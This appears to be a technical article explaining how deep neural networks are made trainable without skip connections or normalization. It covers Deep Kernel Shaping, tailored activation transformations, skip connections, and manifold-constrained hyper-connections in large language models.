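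Martens and colleagues prove that if the whole network's C map satisfies $C(0)=0$ and has a slope of $\zeta$ at 1, it differs from the identity by at most $2(\zeta - 1)$. A slope near 1 therefore guarantees a nearly linear map, though a map with a large slope at 1 can still be nearly linear over most of its range. For example, $C(c) = 0.9c + 0.1c^{100}$ has a slope of 10.9 at 1 but is almost a straight line except near $c = \pm1$.

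By the chain rule, the slopes of successive layers multiply. A global slope of $\zeta = 1.5$ over 100 layers therefore allows each layer a slope of

$$1.5^{1/100} \approx 1.0041.$$

A layer with the SELU activation function, which was designed to keep the mean and variance of signals stable, has a slope of 1.07. This is close to the linear value of 1, but the slopes multiply across layers, reaching about 1000 after 100 layers and a billion after 300.

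Two of the four constants follow directly from the conditions. $C(0)=0$ requires an average output of zero for Gaussian inputs, which determines $\delta$, and $Q(1)=1$ requires an output variance of 1, which determines $\gamma$. A numerical solver then finds $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In effect, $\beta$ picks a point on the activation curve and $\alpha$ zooms in on it. For tanh with 100 layers and $\zeta = 1.5$, the solution is

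$$\hat\phi(u) = 14.9\,\big(\tanh(0.090u - 0.560) + 0.505\big).$$

The network maps inputs of −3, 0 and 3 to about −2.63, −0.05 and 3.34. Each unit uses a short, slightly curved stretch of the tanh function.

ReLU fits the method less well. Stretching its input has the same effect as stretching its output, so only three constants are free, and Martens and colleagues drop the condition on $Q'(1)$. The transformed ReLU bends at an input of −2.58, so only one Gaussian input in 200 falls on the flat part at initialization, whereas none ever does in the "too linear" ReLU network.

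If a network has branches, the limit applies to every part of it. Suppose a skip connection bypasses $D$ layers, each with a slope of $\psi$, and the network adds both paths with equal weight. The whole then has a slope of only $(1+\psi^D)/2$, but the bypassed layers alone have a slope of $\psi^D$. DKS limits the larger slope, so that the bypassed layers remain trainable too.

### How much nonlinearity is best?

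Martens and colleagues trained 100-layer networks with global slopes $\zeta$ from barely above 1 to 10,000. If the nonlinear part of each layer is mainly quadratic, as it is for the transformed tanh at $\zeta = 1.5$, each layer lowers the similarity $c$ between two inputs by an amount proportional to $c(1-c)$, and the whole network divides $c/(1-c)$ by roughly $\zeta$.

| Global slope $\zeta$ | Slope per layer | Similarity of 0.5 becomes | Training speed |
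|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.00001 | 0.500 | Much slower |
| 1.01 | 1.0001 | 0.498 | Competitive |
| 1.5 | 1.0041 | 0.40 | Fastest |
| 100 | 1.047 | 0.01 | Competitive |
| 10,000 | 1.096 | below 0.0001 | Slower |

The paper's main text groups 10,000, the value in the last row, with the values at which networks trained significantly more slowly, but an appendix describes the speed as "quite respectable" though suboptimal. At 1.00001, training was very slow.

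A wide range of values works. At $\zeta = 100$, two inputs with a similarity of 0.5 have almost no similarity at the network's output, but the network still trains at a competitive speed. Larger slopes, up to a point, tended to speed up training slightly, while smaller ones slightly improved accuracy on new images. Networks with 200 or more layers sometimes needed a slope as low as 1.1 to train stably. Martens and colleagues suspect that the theory becomes inaccurate at such depths because the layers are not very wide.

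Starting out linear is not harmful in itself. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a "looks linear" method in 2017, which gives every ReLU unit a mirror image and starts the two with opposite outgoing weights. Since $\phi(x) - \phi(-x) = x$ for a ReLU, the layer computes

$$W\phi(x) - W\phi(-x) = Wx,$$

and the entire network is exactly linear. But as soon as training changes the two sets of weights in different ways, the layer becomes nonlinear. What matters is how far the weights have to move before the nonlinearity takes effect. In tests by Martens and colleagues, looks-linear networks trained about as fast as DKS networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. With a stronger optimizer they diverged at every setting tried, perhaps because large steps broke the symmetry too abruptly.

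### Results on ImageNet

For their main tests on ImageNet, Martens and colleagues removed the skip connections and batch normalization from ResNet-101, a residual network with about 100 layers. Deep networks usually train badly without these components. An automatic search chose the learning-rate schedule separately for each method, so no method had to use a schedule tuned for another.

With K-FAC, an optimizer that rescales each gradient using an approximation of the loss curvature, the stripped networks with DKS trained as fast as the standard ResNet. Martens and colleagues knew of no earlier case of this on ImageNet. Stripped networks with ordinary or edge-of-chaos starting weights remained much slower, even with K-FAC. With SGD, DKS still beat these alternatives but no longer matched the ResNet.

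With skip connections restored but still no normalization, DKS networks with ReLU or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU) matched the standard ResNet's training speed even with SGD. The skip connections carried most of each signal, with weights of $\sqrt{0.95}$ on the skip path and $\sqrt{0.05}$ on the layers it bypassed. With K-FAC, the skip connections made no difference to speed except in ReLU networks, where they compensated for the missing fourth condition.

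K-FAC's advantage may come from taking larger steps in directions where the loss curves little, whereas SGD uses one learning rate for all directions. Martens and colleagues leave the explanation open. They also compared networks with transformed activation functions to networks that keep the original functions and absorb the transformation's constants into the starting weights, so that both versions compute the same function at the start. The transformed version trained faster with SGD, but the two versions differed little with K-FAC. Part of the benefit under SGD must therefore come from how the network is parameterized.

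DKS worked with twelve activation functions in these tests and, according to the paper, even with the logistic sigmoid, whose saturation had caused trouble in early deep networks. DKS's main weakness was generalization, with accuracy on new ImageNet images a few percentage points below that of standard ResNets.

### Tailored activation functions

Zhang and colleagues set out to close this gap and to find a method that suits ReLU-like functions. Their Tailored Activation Transformation uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant $a$ instead of setting them to zero. After rescaling, its maps are

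$$Q(q) = q, \qquad C(c) = c + \frac{(1-a)^2}{\pi(1+a^2)}\left(\sqrt{1-c^2} - c\arccos c\right).$$

An ordinary ReLU has $a = 0$, and at $a = 1$ the function is linear. The signal size is stable for every $q$, not just for $q$ near 1. The slope of the C map at 1 is always exactly 1, so DKS's measure of nonlinearity doesn't help here. Also requiring $C(0) = 0$ would force the network to be linear.

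Zhang and colleagues instead fix the output similarity of two perpendicular inputs, $C_f(0) = \eta$, where $C_f$ is the C map of the whole network. They set $\eta$ to 0.9 or 0.95 and solve for $a$. With 100 layers and $\eta = 0.9$, this gives $a \approx 0.57$. The tailored network keeps much more of the differences between inputs than an ordinary ReLU network of this depth, though as a whole it is not close to the identity. For smooth functions such as tanh, which have no such formula, the method fixes the second derivative of the C map at 1, which adds up over the layers.

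The table shows the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each network classified correctly after 90 passes through the training data. "Plain" networks have neither skip connections nor normalization. The DKS column gives the best result among three activation functions.

| Layers | Optimizer | Standard ResNet | Plain, ReLU | Plain, DKS | Plain, tailored ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 76.4 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
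| 50 | SGD | 76.3 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 77.8 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| 101 | SGD | 77.9 | 41.6 | 69.8 | 70.0 |

Both methods improve greatly on the plain ReLU network with SGD but differ little from each other. Longer training helps more. After 180 passes with K-FAC, the tailored network came within 0.6 points of the ResNet at 50 layers and within 1.7 at 101. Zhang and colleagues also tried the initial weights for dynamical isometry from Pennington's and Xiao's papers in tanh networks. These gave worse accuracy than the reported edge-of-chaos weights, so isometry at the start is evidently not the only thing that matters.

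The default batch size in these tests, 1024 images, is too large for SGD to use efficiently. But even with batches of 128, the 50-layer tailored network reached only 72.7% with SGD, compared with 74.5% with K-FAC. SGD caught up after a little more than twice as many passes. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that plain networks have a less favourable loss curvature than ResNets, which slows down simple optimizers.

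### Skip connections

With a skip connection, a block of layers computes

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

The block's Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of $F_l$. If $F_l$ is small, the block is nearly linear whatever activation functions it contains. Some methods make $F_l$ small at the start of training by setting the last weights of each block to zero.

In a standard ResNet, $F_l$ does not start out small, but its share of the signal shrinks with depth. De and Smith pointed this out in 2020, and Martens and colleagues derived the C map for a close variant of the ResNet. Normalization inside each block ensures that $F_l$ adds 1 to the mean squared activation. If the block's input has a mean square of $q$, its C map is

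$$C_{\text{block}}(c) = \frac{q\,c + C_F(c)}{q+1},$$

where $C_F$ is the C map of $F_l$. The nonlinear part has a weight of 1/2 in the first block, 1/3 in the second and so on. In an unbroken run of 50 blocks, these weights add up to 3.5. If all blocks gave equal weight to both paths, the sum would be 25.

Real ResNets interrupt this growth a few times, where the number of channels changes. Even so, a 152-layer ResNet maps all similarities to values above 0.94, so the angle between two signals can be up to 20 degrees, compared with 5 degrees in a plain ReLU network with 100 layers. Normalization cannot do this alone. When Zhang and colleagues used SGD to train a 101-layer network with batch normalization but no skip connections, it reached only 43.4%.

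Tailored activation functions and skip connections can have the same effect on the C map at initialization. A plain leaky-ReLU network has the same C map as a residual ReLU network without normalization whose skip path carries a share $w^2 = 2a/(1+a^2)$ of the mean squared activation. For $a = 0.57$ this share is 86%. The plain network still did worse in the experiments, which suggests that skip connections do more than improve the initial C map. With both tailored activations and skip connections, networks without normalization matched the standard ResNet to within 0.3 points in three of the four settings in the table and fell 0.6 points short in the fourth.

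Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand conclude that skip connections also help in ways unrelated to trainability. Their first argument is that a residual network can compute functions that a plain network of the same width and depth cannot. Take a block with a single ReLU unit that computes $x + \max(0, x)$. Its slope is 1 for negative $x$ and 2 for positive $x$. A single ReLU unit without a skip connection has a slope of zero on one side, so it cannot match the block. Two units can:

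$$2\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x).$$

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand show more generally that a plain layer of twice the width, followed by an extra linear layer, can imitate a residual block. Half of the wide layer's units carry the input through a nearly linear region of the activation function.

Their second argument is an experiment comparing networks whose nonlinear paths vary in length with networks whose paths are all equally long. Training both from scratch would mix up what they can represent with how easily they train, so the experiment starts from a trained network and gradually makes its ReLU units linear, with a penalty on the remaining nonlinear ones. In one version, each channel becomes linear separately, so signals can take short or long nonlinear paths, as in a ResNet. In the other, whole layers become linear at once, so every path passes through the same number of nonlinear layers.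 The networks with paths of different lengths consistently performed better.

This design removes most of the difficulty of training, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of path length. Choosing a slope for each channel gives the network many more options than choosing one for each layer, which could account for some of the advantage. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand suggest that networks with varied path lengths match the structure of natural data better. If so, plain networks may never fully match their performance.

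### Hyper-connections

Large language models also rely on skip connections, and recent designs widen them. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single skip path with $n$ parallel streams. Stacked as the rows of a matrix $x_l$, the streams follow

$$x_{l+1} = H_l^{\text{res}}\,x_l + (H_l^{\text{post}})^T F_l\big(H_l^{\text{pre}}\,x_l\big).$$

The row vector $H_l^{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $H_l^{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H_l^{\text{res}}$ mixes them. A signal that stays on the skip path is multiplied by each mixing matrix in turn, so the skip path is a deep linear network of width $n$, except that its matrices vary with the input.

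This caused problems when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000. The largest factor by which products of mixing matrices could amplify a signal or gradient peaked at about 3000. Over 60 matrices, an average gain of 1.14 per matrix would be enough to produce this. Fixing every mixing matrix at the identity would have restored stability but lost most of the benefit of hyper-connections. In a separate test, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of that reduction.

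Manifold-constrained hyper-connections require each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix preserves the average of the streams and cannot increase the length of any vector. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth. To obtain such a matrix, the network makes all entries positive and then rescales rows and columns alternately, 20 times.

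With this constraint, the largest gain fell from nearly 3000 to about 1.6. It stayed above 1 because 20 rounds of rescaling only approximate the constraint. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary skip connections, and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 43.8 to 51.0. Unconstrained hyper-connections reached 48.9, so most of this improvement came from having several streams, while the constraint mainly improved stability.

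Later work tries to satisfy the constraint exactly. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) builds each mixing matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. One reason it gives is that the approximate method's errors can accumulate with depth. Four streams have 24 permutations, but eight have 40,320. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) avoids this growth with a construction that needs only $(n-1)^2$ free parameters for $n$ streams, or 9 for four streams and 49 for eight, and can still produce every doubly stochastic matrix.

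Even an exact constraint prevents only growth. Consider a mixing matrix for two streams:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It preserves the average of the streams but multiplies their difference by 0.9. After 60 such layers, less than 0.2% of the original difference remains. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that in practice the products over 30, 60 and 90 layers are almost uniform matrices, which replace every stream with approximately the average of all streams. For this average, the network is exactly an ordinary residual network. The streams can still differ because recent layers add new differences, but older differences fade. *cmHC* (2026) addresses the opposite fault, streams that mix too little, and tries to balance the two.

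Guo and colleagues proposed orthogonal mixing matrices, which would preserve differences between streams at any depth, as in a deep linear network, but do not generally preserve the average. The only matrices that are both orthogonal and doubly stochastic are permutation matrices, which reorder the streams without mixing them.
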